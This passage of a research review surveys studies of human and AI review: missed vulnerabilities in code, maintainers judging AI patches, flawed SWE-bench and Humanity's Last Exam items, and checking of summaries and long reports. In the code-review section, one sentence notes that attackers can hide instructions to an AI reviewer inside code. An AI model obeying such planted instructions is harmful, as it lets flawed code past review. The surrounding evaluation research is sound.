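The comparison is better evidence about which flaws reviewers miss. Reviewers more often caught flaws they could recognise from a few lines, such as an unsafe function or a wrongly calculated buffer size. They more often missed flaws that required running the code or understanding a larger part of it, and were more likely to miss a vulnerability when a change touched more directories. Developers who had done more reviews were also more likely to miss a vulnerability, but they may get harder changes, so this doesn't show that experience makes people worse. In the 2021 experiment, people who reviewed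 code more often were better at finding the planted flaw, while years of professional experience made no significant difference.

### Developers working with AI-written code

*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) tested developers on code that an AI had just written for them. Only 2 participants in 14 coding sessions caught security flaws that the task had not mentioned. One saw at once that the AI's code for updating a profile took the user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could have changed anyone else's account. The other asked the AI whether there were further security concerns and learned from its answer, rather than from reading the code, that the code was vulnerable to attacks that overload a server.

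The other 12 either did not check for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws. Two out of 14 is 14%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 43%. This is close to the 12% achieved in 2022 by reviewers of human-written code who were not instructed to check for security, but the tasks differed too much to show whether AI-written code is harder to review.

### How maintainers judged AI patches and human patches

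METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a larger study in March 2026. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks based on real problems in open-source Python projects. An AI receives the project's code and a description of the problem, then writes a patch, which passes if it satisfies hidden tests. METR wanted to know whether the projects would accept the patches that pass.

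Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. They were not told who or what had written each patch, and they could accept it or request changes.

Experienced developers accepted only about 68% of the 47 human patches (95% interval about 54% to 80%), even though the projects had already merged them. An expert's decision to merge is therefore a noisy measure, since a second expert would often have asked for more work.

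This does not mean that maintainers are wrong a third of the time. On average, they rated the human patches as about 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of the patches as at least 80% of the way there. Many rejections were evidently about finishing touches, on which maintainers can reasonably disagree. A project's standards may also have changed since it merged the patch. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks, and METR paid a bonus for reviews that other maintainers rated highly, which may have encouraged them to find fault. Each patch seems to have had only one reviewer, so the study can't separate differences between maintainers from inconsistency in one person's decisions.

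METR adjusted for the 68% by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the share of patches that maintainers would merge was still 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass.

The adjustment assumes that noise only ever causes rejections. Suppose maintainers accept a share a of the patches that deserve merging and a share w of those that don't. If a share q of a model's patches deserve merging, the acceptance rate is

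aq + w(1 − q)

METR's method estimates the share of patches that deserve merging by dividing the overall acceptance rate by the rate at which reviewers accept deserving patches. This is correct only if reviewers never accept a patch that doesn't deserve merging. Suppose they accept 68% of the patches that deserve merging and 10% of those that don't. An acceptance rate of 34% then means that about 41% of the patches deserve merging, but METR's method would give 50%. The human patches can't be used to estimate how often reviewers wrongly accept a patch, because METR included none that the projects had originally turned down.

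The 31 patches that failed the tests covered 27 tasks. The maintainers' reviews suggested that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of those tasks. If the tests are right, this is weak evidence that maintainers rarely approve broken code. However, they may have rejected some of it for its style, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

### Flawed tasks that passed human validation

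Human reviewers screened the tests in SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 experienced developers checked 1,699 tasks from an older set for vague descriptions and for tests that would reject valid solutions. Three people checked each task separately, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to remove it. This process removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that this was probably too many, but wanted high confidence in the 500 it kept.

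In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, the ones that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they raised. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

| Flaw | Share of the 138 audited tasks |
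|---|---|
| Tests demand details that a correct solution need not have | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description leaves out | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |

In one task, the tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a programmer who solves the problem but gives the function another name fails.

About 82 tasks were flawed, so at least 16% of the approved tasks were defective. Calculating the wrong approval rate, meaning the share of bad tasks that were approved, would require knowing how many of the removed tasks were really bad. The 59.4% figure doesn't describe the whole set because OpenAI audited tasks on which a strong model had struggled.

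The second group of engineers had advantages over the first. More of them looked at each task, and the way the tasks were chosen already suggested problems, much as the security instruction did in the 2022 experiment. A reviewer can also see from a model's failed attempts which correct solutions a test would reject, which is hard to imagine from the test alone. OpenAI had suggested in 2024 that CriticGPT, its model for critiquing code, might help with this kind of checking.

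OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents (models that can read files and run programs) investigated these and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the full set. In a separate review, five engineers checked each suspicious task, which gave 249 broken tasks (34.1%). The engineers more often said that the main problem was tests that checked too little and would let incomplete solutions pass (9.4% of the full set, against 4.1% for the agents and researcher). Neither count includes flaws in the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

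### The case for ending human review

If reviewers miss this much, one response is to stop relying on them. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that AI agents should replace mandatory human review for most changes. The paper presents no new experiment. Its argument has three parts:

1. Agents can do everything that review is for, including finding defects, enforcing style and keeping the team informed, at lower cost.
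2. Having people review AI-written code is a dead end. Reviewers approve code because it looks right and the tests pass, and they can't keep up with the amount that AI produces.
3. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their time on review, and the defects that only they would catch are becoming fewer.

Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which the law requires a named person to be responsible. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, another 2026 proposal, instead has an agent look for errors before a person does a full review.

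The human experiments support part of the second claim. Reviewers who found 12% of planted vulnerabilities provided little protection against them. But a short instruction raised that rate to 54%, so the low figure partly reflects how teams ask for reviews. Contrary to Monperrus's prediction, METR's maintainers rejected more than half of the AI patches that had passed automatic tests, even though they knew the patches had passed. These maintainers were paid to review carefully, and a tired developer with a long queue may behave differently.

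Some of the evidence for the first claim is weak. Monperrus relies on high scores on SWE-bench, but those measure how well agents fix problems, which is only weak evidence of how well they find flaws in other people's changes. In its first audit, OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested had been trained on some of the tasks or solutions.

### How many real vulnerabilities AI reviewers find

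Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a more direct test in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*. They collected 265 changes that introduced or failed to remove a vulnerability in nine large projects, including the browser Firefox and the encryption library OpenSSL. Each AI agent saw the change, its description and the rest of the code, and earned credit only if it explained the cause of the vulnerability. Another AI, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the explanations. Recall, the share of vulnerabilities detected, varied widely.

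| AI reviewer | Vulnerabilities found (of 265) | Detection rate | First reported problem was the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 207 | 78.1% | 46–56% |
| GPT-6 sol | 202 | 76.2% | 45–57% |
| GLM 5.3 | 198 | 74.7% | 50–58% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 196 | 74.0% | 47–55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 157 | 59.2% | 41–48% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 148 | 55.8% | 44–46% |
| GPT-6 luna | 147 | 55.5% | 43–46% |
| MiniMax M3 | 86 | 32.5% | 20–27% |

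(The last column gives ranges because the judge did not always record which reported problem earned the credit.)

These are strong results on difficult code, and AI reviewers are improving quickly. In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (September 2025), Amro and Alalfi found that GitHub's AI reviewer often missed serious vulnerabilities, including SQL injection, and mostly commented on minor issues like style and spelling. In the 2026 test, GPT-6 sol found 58 vulnerabilities that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 sol, had missed, and missed only four that GPT-5.6 sol had found.

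The agents' 78% is not directly comparable with the 54% that instructed developers achieved, because the developers reviewed short Java programs and the agents reviewed changes to some of the most complex software in use. A more important limitation is that Yang and colleagues used only changes that the projects had merged before anyone reported the vulnerability, so the 265 changes exclude any flaw that a human reviewer caught in time. The test therefore shows that agents would catch many of the flaws that existing checks miss, which is a good reason to add them. It doesn't show whether agents could replace human reviewers, because that depends on the flaws that reviewers catch and agents miss, which the set excludes.

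The study has no false alarm rate either. Agents also reviewed repaired versions of the changes, and the judge never credited them with finding the vulnerability that the repair had removed. But many of their reports listed other problems, and nobody checked how many were real. Even for the best agents, the first problem listed was the right one only about half the time, so someone has to work through the rest. In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in the right file but gave the wrong cause. The developers in 2021 who mistook an ordinary bug for the vulnerability made the same error.

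Monperrus expects a single agent to miss things and proposes requiring several to agree before a change goes through. In Yang and colleagues' results, the eight agents together found 242 of the vulnerabilities (91%) and missed 23. If their mistakes had been independent, all eight would have been expected to miss only about 0.05 vulnerabilities. Models from different companies evidently miss some of the same vulnerabilities, and requiring all of them to approve would also let a false alarm from any one of them block a change. Monperrus concedes that an attacker can hide instructions to the AI inside the code, a weakness human reviewers don't have, and that no complete defence exists.

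The Chromium OS reviews could allow a fairer comparison, because they include 516 cases where people caught a flaw and 374 where they missed one. Running agents on both groups, along with a sample of changes without flaws, would show how much protection a project loses when it drops human review. The reviews are public and date from 2019 or earlier, so the experimenters would first have to check that the agents hadn't learned the answers in training.

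## Checking summaries and answers about long documents

A reviewer can check a program by running it, but a rater who doubts a summary has to go back to the source. When the source is long, reading it is most of the work of checking the summary.

### Faithful, true and complete

A claim in a summary is faithful if the source supports it, whether or not the claim is true. If an article gives the wrong date for a battle, a summary that repeats the date is faithful, and one that corrects it without comment is not. A faithful summary can also be incomplete, as when a one-sentence summary of a novel leaves out almost everything.

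A rater in a hurry can also state a preference between summaries without checking either against the source. Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) point out in *STORYSUMM* that people can judge readability from the summary alone, but must check several sentences against many paragraphs to judge faithfulness.

Checking takes longer as the source grows because someone has to read it. At 250 words a minute, a text of 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) takes about 15 minutes and a typical novel about six hours. Keyword search saves time only when the summary and the source use the same words. Length may also lead raters to mark correct details as errors. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), 124 online workers marked errors in short highlights drawn from longer descriptions, and only 24% passed the attention checks. The researchers suspect that workers who couldn't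 quickly find a detail in the source marked it as an error.

### Looking for what is missing

A rater can check a false claim by looking it up, but has no fixed set of claims to verify when looking for omissions, as *OmitEHR* (2026) points out. The rater has to know what the source contains, decide which parts matter and then look for each of them in the summary. Deciding what matters is itself uncertain. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), two AI models graded the importance of details from medical consultations, and their agreement (κ) was only 0.18. A different pair of models, given written criteria, reached 0.66.

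AI judges are worse at finding omissions than at finding added or altered statements. Fox and colleagues tested eight AI judge designs on pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single error. The judges scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where chance is 50%. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the seven that no AI reviewer caught were all omissions.

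It is less clear that people share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. Physicians know what a clinical note should contain, which gives them a list to check against, and a lay reader of an unfamiliar report may do worse. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, 10 physicians commented on 147 AI summaries of patients' records and reported missing information more often than invented information (46 omissions and 5 invented statements, according to *OmitEHR*). These counts include only the errors the physicians noticed, so they don't give a detection rate.

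### How much a time limit matters

The QuALITY test set, which Xu and colleagues used with lay raters, provides a direct measure of what hurrying does. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, built it from stories and articles averaging about 5,000 tokens:

1. Writers read a whole passage and wrote ten questions about it, each with four options. They earned a bonus for questions that were hard but had one clear answer.
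2. Five people tried each question under time pressure. They could study the question and options first, but then had 45 seconds to answer, with the passage visible for only 40 of them.
3. Three or five people read the passage with no time limit and answered the same question. They also said whether it was clear and answerable.
4. The researchers kept a question if most untimed readers found it clear and a majority agreed on the answer. They called it "hard" if most of the timed readers had got it wrong.

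This produced 6,737 questions, half of them hard.

| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Best AI model of 2021 without the passage | 43.3% |
| Individual readers with 45 seconds | 48.2% |
| Individual readers with no limit | 91.2% |
| Majority of three new readers with no limit | 93.5% |

The timed and untimed readers came from the same pool of 45 people, so the 43-point gap isn't a difference in ability. It may be slightly too large, because the untimed readers' answers helped set the gold labels. New readers, whose answers didn't affect the labels, did just as well by majority vote.

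The timed readers scored well above 25%, but the wording of the options may account for some of that margin. An AI model trained on such questions scored 43.3% without seeing the passage. Practice also raised the readers' timed accuracy, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last.

The gap is even wider on hard questions, but it exaggerates the effect of time. A question counted as hard only if no more than two of the five timed readers answered it correctly, so their accuracy on these questions was at most 40%. The majority of untimed readers was right on 89.1% of them. Some questions must have been classed as hard because the timed readers guessed badly. Xu and colleagues' raters, who had about three minutes per question, scored between the timed and untimed readers.

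The time limit may lower accuracy mainly by stopping people from finding the right passage. *L-Eval* (2023), which corrected or deleted faulty questions in a sample from QuALITY, found that extracted paragraphs were enough to answer most of the questions. In any case, when lay raters do badly on long texts in an experiment, the reason may be that they were paid for too little time.

### Three ways to label the same summaries

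Subbiah and colleagues removed most of the reading burden and still found that people missed many errors. They took 32 amateur stories from Reddit, averaging about 770 words, and had three AI models summarise each one. They then labelled the 96 summaries as faithful or unfaithful in three ways:

- Three freelancers judged every sentence. A summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them objected to the same sentence.
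- Three of the researchers judged whole summaries and discussed each disagreement until they agreed. This took about ten hours.
- GPT-4 listed possible errors, and three other freelancers considered the list before judging the summary.

The freelancers who worked sentence by sentence agreed almost perfectly with one another (κ = 0.85) but poorly with the researchers (κ = 0.36) and with the group that saw GPT-4's lists (κ = 0.20). The researchers found 19 unfaithful summaries that the freelancers had passed, and missed 11 that the freelancers had caught. Before their discussions, all three researchers had agreed on only 46% of the summaries.

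Subbiah and colleagues then merged the results. They accepted every error that the first two methods found, and errors from the third only if a manual check confirmed them. By this merged label, 60 of the 96 summaries were unfaithful.

| Method | Unfaithful summaries caught (of 60) | Faithful summaries flagged (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, sentence by sentence | 35 (58%) | 0 |
| Researchers, with discussion | 43 (72%) | 0 |
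| Freelancers with GPT-4's list | 50 (83%) | 15 (42%) |

The zeros mean little, because the merged label counts as a real error anything the first two methods flagged. GPT-4's lists helped people catch more errors but also led them to accept many that weren't there.

These results make any single set of gold labels doubtful. If the researchers' labels had been gold, the freelancers would have appeared to raise 11 false alarms, all of which count as real errors under the merged label. If the freelancers' labels had been gold, a rater who judged every summary correctly would have scored only 74%, because 25 of the real errors the rater found would have counted as false alarms. The freelancers' high agreement with each other would have hidden this problem.

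Even the merged label is probably incomplete. The researchers caught 24 of the 35 unfaithful summaries that the freelancers found, or 69%. If they caught the same share of all unfaithful summaries, there would be about 63. But an error that one group spots easily is likely to be easy for the other too, so the researchers' real detection rate was probably lower and the total higher.

The choice of raters matters at least as much as the method. In a preliminary test, Subbiah and colleagues asked four workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to judge each summary, and passed it if at least three called it faithful. 97% of the summaries passed, so at most 3 of the 60 unfaithful ones failed. Balanced accuracy was therefore at most 52.5%, about the same as guessing. Freelancers from another site, Upwork, approved 64% on the same task.

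### Summaries of whole books

Paying raters to read a novel for every summary is too expensive. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) therefore hired 14 people who had already read recent books for pleasure. Five AI models summarised each of 26 books, which averaged 121,000 tokens, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. A reader who knew the book labelled each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and gave reasons and, where possible, a quotation. Readers had the full text and a search tool.

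Checking one book's five summaries took about 11 hours, or about five minutes per claim, not counting the time the reader had already spent on the book. It cost $200 per book and $5,200 for the whole project. Readers rated 91% of the claims by the best model, Claude 3 Opus, as faithful, compared with about 70% for the weakest. About half of the unfaithful claims analysed could be refuted only by indirect reasoning, so searching for one contradicting sentence would not have been enough.

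For two of the books, Kim and colleagues found a second reader, who agreed with the first on 91.3% of 115 claims (κ = 0.62). That is good agreement for a task this difficult, but StorySumm shows that agreement does little to guarantee accuracy. They planted no errors, so nobody knows what share of the unfaithful claims the readers caught.

In their comments, the readers also complained of missing information in 52% of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus and 85% of those by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Checking claims one by one can't detect these omissions.

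Kim and colleagues tested whether AI could do the checking instead, using 723 claims, 69 of which readers had marked unfaithful. They measured F1, which combines the share of flagged claims that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful claims that are flagged. Flagging every claim would score 0.17. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.25 when given five passages retrieved from the book and 0.39 when given the entire book. Claude 3 Opus scored 0.58 with the entire book, but the researchers considered it too unreliable to replace people.

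AI models have since become much better at reading. On hard QuALITY questions, the best model scored 46.7% in 2021, while GPT-5-mini scored 80.6% in Xu and colleagues' study. But those texts are a small fraction of a novel's length, and no one seems to have repeated the FABLES test with current models. Fox and colleagues' results also suggest that AI checkers still miss omissions in texts far shorter than a book.

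### Specialists checking long AI reports

AI systems can now search the web and write long reports that draw on dozens of papers. Such a report has no single source, so it has to be checked against the literature. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) measured how well specialists do this. They recruited PhD students who had published in fields such as public health and control theory. Each student wrote research questions, AI systems answered them with reports, and the student chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The students judged whether the literature as a whole supported each claim, which is closer to judging truth than faithfulness to a source.

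The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the rest. They had inserted errors into 120 of these, such as a misattributed citation or a reversed cause and effect, and the other 23 were sound. The students knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on them. They judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

That score is hard to interpret, though it looks close to a coin flip, because most of the claims contained errors. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The students gave 87 correct verdicts, so they caught between 64 and 87 of the 120 errors (53% to 73%), depending on how many of the 23 sound claims they approved. Their balanced accuracy could be anything from 36% to 77%. Whatever the split, these specialists missed more than a quarter of the planted errors in reports from their own fields.

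The work was also slow, taking over 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim, including several rounds of rechecking. At that rate, a report with 200 claims would take about 85 hours. In a pilot, a difficult claim could take hours, and people's attention declined as they worked through a report.

In three further rounds, the students saw verdicts and reasons from increasingly capable AI checkers and could revise their answers. Their accuracy rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. No group rechecked the claims without AI, so some of the gain may come from checking the claims a second time. The paper also breaks down individual decisions, apparently for the first of these rounds. The students' accuracy rose from 62% to 92% on the 104 claims that the AI judged correctly, but fell from 59% to 49% on the 39 that it got wrong, a loss of four claims.

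AI checkers now do well on such reports. Huang and colleagues' system scored 83.4% with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5 on 621 claims, while older checkers that rely on search snippets scored below 60%. These figures probably overstate the new system's accuracy, because the students revised the gold labels after reading its arguments.

In *NewsBench* (2026), news specialists who judged claims in AI-written reports had fairly low agreement with one another. A fact-checker then reviewed more than 200 claims that the specialists had accepted and an AI judge had called false, and found that in 60% of cases the AI was right or the claim was ambiguous in an identifiable way. For example, one report said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, but some remained. The fact-checker reviewed only claims on which the AI and the specialists disagreed, so the 60% is not the specialists'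 overall error rate.

### Answers with a source attached

People do better when the source is one short article. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 lay people to judge AI answers to questions about three popular-science articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw only an AI's explanation of the answer. The paper reports accuracy and the share of answers accepted, which readers can use to estimate detection and false alarm rates.

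| Help shown | Seconds per correct judgement | Accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 85.7% | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 83.1% | about 81% | about 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 80.8% | about 40% | about 2% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, even though people with the AI explanation caught far fewer errors. With the full article, lay people caught roughly three in four wrong answers, taking under a minute per answer. The researchers had asked an AI to invent plausible wrong answers, and some were easy to refute, such as one that placed a Scottish study in Alberta. For answers that combined several parts of the article, accuracy was lower, and the full article had a clearer advantage over the AI explanation.

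Checking takes longer when people choose the claims themselves. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people used a set of checking tools on data-driven articles and reached about six verdicts per 24-minute session, or one every four minutes.

Irons and colleagues excluded responses from people who hadn't opened the supporting information, but in ordinary use most people don't open it. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports that users of AI chat systems hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every system tested, yet were still satisfied with the answers. Of 30 reviewers of scientific papers who answered a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 23 said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 said they had never suspected a fake one.

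None of these studies of citation habits measured what share of faulty citations people catch in a long AI report, or how long it takes them. The closest evidence comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a small study of people answering questions with ChatGPT. In 11 cases, people answered correctly after ChatGPT had answered incorrectly, and in 7 of those they had checked its sources. In another 4 cases, people checked the sources and still agreed with the wrong answer.

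## Scientific claims: specialist questions, flawed papers and predicted results

A rater can check a summary against its source, but many scientific claims have no single source to check. A computer can verify some mathematical proofs, but for other claims the rater has to rely on knowledge of the subject. Specialists do much better than chance on hard exam questions. But they find only a quarter to a third of the serious errors that experimenters plant in research papers, and in one experiment they did no better than chance at predicting which research ideas would work.

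### Questions that outsiders can't look up

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They wanted questions that a clever person from another field couldn't answer by searching the web, and they built the set in stages:

1. A specialist, who held or was working towards a PhD in the field, wrote a question and explained the answer.
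2. Another specialist in the same field answered it and suggested improvements, and the writer revised it.
3. A third specialist answered the revised question.
4. Three skilled outsiders, who were specialists in other fields, tried to answer it with unrestricted access to the web.

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises results in which non-specialists spent more than 30 minutes on the average question and got 34% right. Guessing would give 25%. Specialists got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised in retrospect.

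On this many questions, a score of 34% is too far above the 25% expected from guessing to be luck, but it is only slightly better. Someone who knew 12% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 34%, while someone who knew 53% would score 65%. Half an hour of searching therefore gave capable people very little of what specialists knew.

The specialists' score measures how often they agreed with the question's writer. When they disagreed, either could have been wrong, so 65% may understate the specialists' accuracy.

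Most researchers now use the GPQA Diamond subset, 198 questions that both specialists who checked them answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. Human scores from the original study mean little on this subset because those scores determined which questions were included. Three outsiders tried each question and at most one could have answered correctly, so their accuracy on Diamond can't exceed 33%. The lay raters in Xu and colleagues' 2026 study, who could use AI tools, scored about 38% on it.

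### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 even harder questions, on subjects from Roman inscriptions to abstract mathematics. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected them. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions, with $500,000 in prizes for the best. The organisers tried each question on several leading AI models and kept it only if the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the subject then commented on each one, and organisers and reviewers approved the final set in another round.

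Many of the approved questions have wrong answers. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, concluded that published literature contradicted about 29% of the answers in biology and chemistry. Scale AI then rechecked questions of this kind and estimated that 18% of the answers were wrong, or 25% under a rule closer to FutureHouse's. The difference suggests that specialists often disagree about whether an answer is wrong.

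In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited the whole set. Outside specialists judged each question, several AI models attempted it repeatedly, and internal reviewers made the final decision.

| Result of the audit | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sound as released | 668 | 27% |
| Corrected | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

One faulty question was about a setup in which a small AI model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects it. The official answer gave the acceptance rate as "less than 1" when both models are the same, but the correct rate is exactly 1.

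The 46% includes corrections that changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, so it isn't the share of wrong answers. The paper's test results allow a better estimate. GPT-5.2's score rose by 38 points on the text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, and by 10 points on all text-only questions. If its score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up about 26% of the text-only questions. The results for most of the other models imply nearly the same share. This is close to FutureHouse's figure, but the auditors used AI answers to help find suspicious questions, so they may have missed errors that the models shared.

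Part of the explanation is that nobody asked the reviewers to verify the answers fully. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that they spent only a few minutes on each question. The AI filter also made their job harder, because when a question's official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong and the question passes the filter.

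If 5% of submitted questions had wrong official answers, and the models failed all of these but only 15% of the sound ones, about 19% of submissions would pass the filter, which is close to the actual share. Of those, 26% would have wrong answers. Under these invented but plausible figures, the filter alone would multiply the error rate by five before any reviewer saw a question. How often reviewers wrongly approve faulty questions is unknown, because nobody has counted how many they rejected.

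### Rejecting an answer and naming its flaw

The human scores on GPQA show how well people answer questions. To measure how well they judge someone else's reasoning, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, collected long answers and arguments in medicine, law, science, mathematics, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Specialists marked the errors. Other specialists and a range of AI models then had to say whether each item was flawed and, if so, name the flaw. A version of Claude Sonnet judged whether they had named the right flaw.

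The table combines the specialists' results, which the extended version of *FindTheFlaws* (2025) gives in more detail, with the best AI results from the 2026 version. In law, Lojban and surgery, each item is one sentence of a longer argument.

| Items judged | Flawed items rejected by specialists | Sound items rejected by specialists | Flaws named by specialists | Flaws named by the best AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
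| AI answers to medical exam questions | 44% | 8% | 34% | 80% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 92% | 7% | 60% | 77% |
| Law | 82% | 4% | 59% | 82% |
| Lojban | 87% | 1% | 87% | 87% |
| Surgery (majority of three clinicians) | 90% | 9% | 85% | 82% |

Specialists often rejected a flawed argument about a program without naming the recorded flaw. Assuming they rejected every argument whose recorded flaw they named, they gave some other reason for about a third of their correct rejections. Some of those reasons may have been valid, because a bad argument can have flaws other than the recorded one.

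The law, Lojban and surgery scores are probably inflated, because the researchers removed every sentence on which the original reviewers had disagreed about whether there was a flaw, leaving the clearer cases.

For the medical items, Recchia and colleagues chose exam questions so that an older version of GPT-4 had answered 80% of them wrongly, then kept the 222 on which at least one of two clinicians agreed with the official answer. Other clinicians judged GPT-4's answers to these questions correctly 57.7% of the time. This looks close to guessing and is well below the 72% they would have scored by calling every answer flawed.

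But the clinicians' balanced accuracy was 68%, with a d′ of about 1.3. They could tell good answers from bad ones to a useful degree, but they were reluctant to reject answers and approved 56% of the flawed ones. Raters may accept a fluent medical answer when they are unsure, and these clinicians would have scored higher overall if they had rejected more answers.

The gold labels are also open to question. Most of the original clinicians had trained in Britain, and the exam was American. They reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question, yet each agreed with the official answers only 51% to 59% of the time. Some apparent errors may reflect differences in medical practice. The exam questions have been public for years, so the answers may have been in the AI models' training data, which would help explain how the best model named 80% of the flaws.

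Partway through, the researchers told the original clinicians that the AI was usually wrong on these questions. One doctor, who answered every question, agreed with the official answer 46% of the time before the warning and 58% after it. The other clinicians' agreement stayed at 54%. The questions after the warning were from a different batch, so the warning may not have caused the one doctor's improvement.

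*FindTheFlaws* also includes arguments that reach the right verdict on a program through faulty reasoning, so a rater who checks only the conclusion would pass all of them. Programmers named the recorded flaw in 26% of these arguments, compared with 40% for the best AI. The human figure is low partly because, in most cases, only one of two programmers had noticed a flaw, and the researchers used that person's account as the gold label and the other's as the human score.

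For the science questions, the researchers rewrote GPQA Diamond. Twenty specialists, most of them with PhDs, checked correct solutions and made the errors in flawed ones subtle enough to fool an outsider. They also marked seven of the 198 original questions as unreliable. The best AI found the first error in 69% of the flawed solutions. The paper compares this with an "expert baseline" of 78.5%, which is the score of an AI model, o3, that was given both the correct and the flawed solution. Nobody has measured how many of these errors human specialists would find.

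AI models also differed more in finding errors than in judging whether solutions were correct. On the GPQA material, GPT-4o judged 70% of solutions correctly and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged 75% correctly. GPT-4o found the first error in only 41% of the flawed solutions, while Claude found it in 65%.

### Errors planted in research papers

Medical journals began testing their reviewers with deliberately flawed papers long before AI could write a paper. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers and asking them to sign their reports*, introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that the British medical journal *BMJ* had already accepted. The 221 reviewers who responded mentioned two on average, and 16% mentioned none. Neither hiding the authors' identities from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a real difference.

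In *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), Baxt and colleagues sent reviewers for an emergency medicine journal a paper on an invented drug trial, with ten major errors. The 203 who reviewed it found about a third of these errors, and 68% missed that the results didn't support the conclusions.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (Schroter and colleagues, 2008) reports the largest of these experiments, which also tested training. The researchers sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Between papers, some reviewers attended a workshop, others received a self-teaching package, and a control group got neither. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. The training had only a small effect.

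These detection rates understate how well reviewers judge whether a paper is sound. A reviewer who finds that the researchers assigned patients to treatments in a biased way has good reason to recommend rejection without listing the other eight errors. Of the 199 reviewers in Baxt and colleagues' study who made a recommendation, 117 wanted to reject the paper, 67 asked for revisions and 15 would have accepted it. We can't calculate an accuracy score from these recommendations because the experimenters didn't send out a sound version of the paper.

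The missed errors still matter to authors and editors. If reviewers name two errors out of eight and ask for revisions, the authors can fix those two and resubmit a paper with six left. Several reviewers will find more, but only if they don't all notice the same ones. In the 2008 experiment, more than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed its biased assignment of patients, but reviewers found the other errors far less often.

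### AI reviews at a large conference

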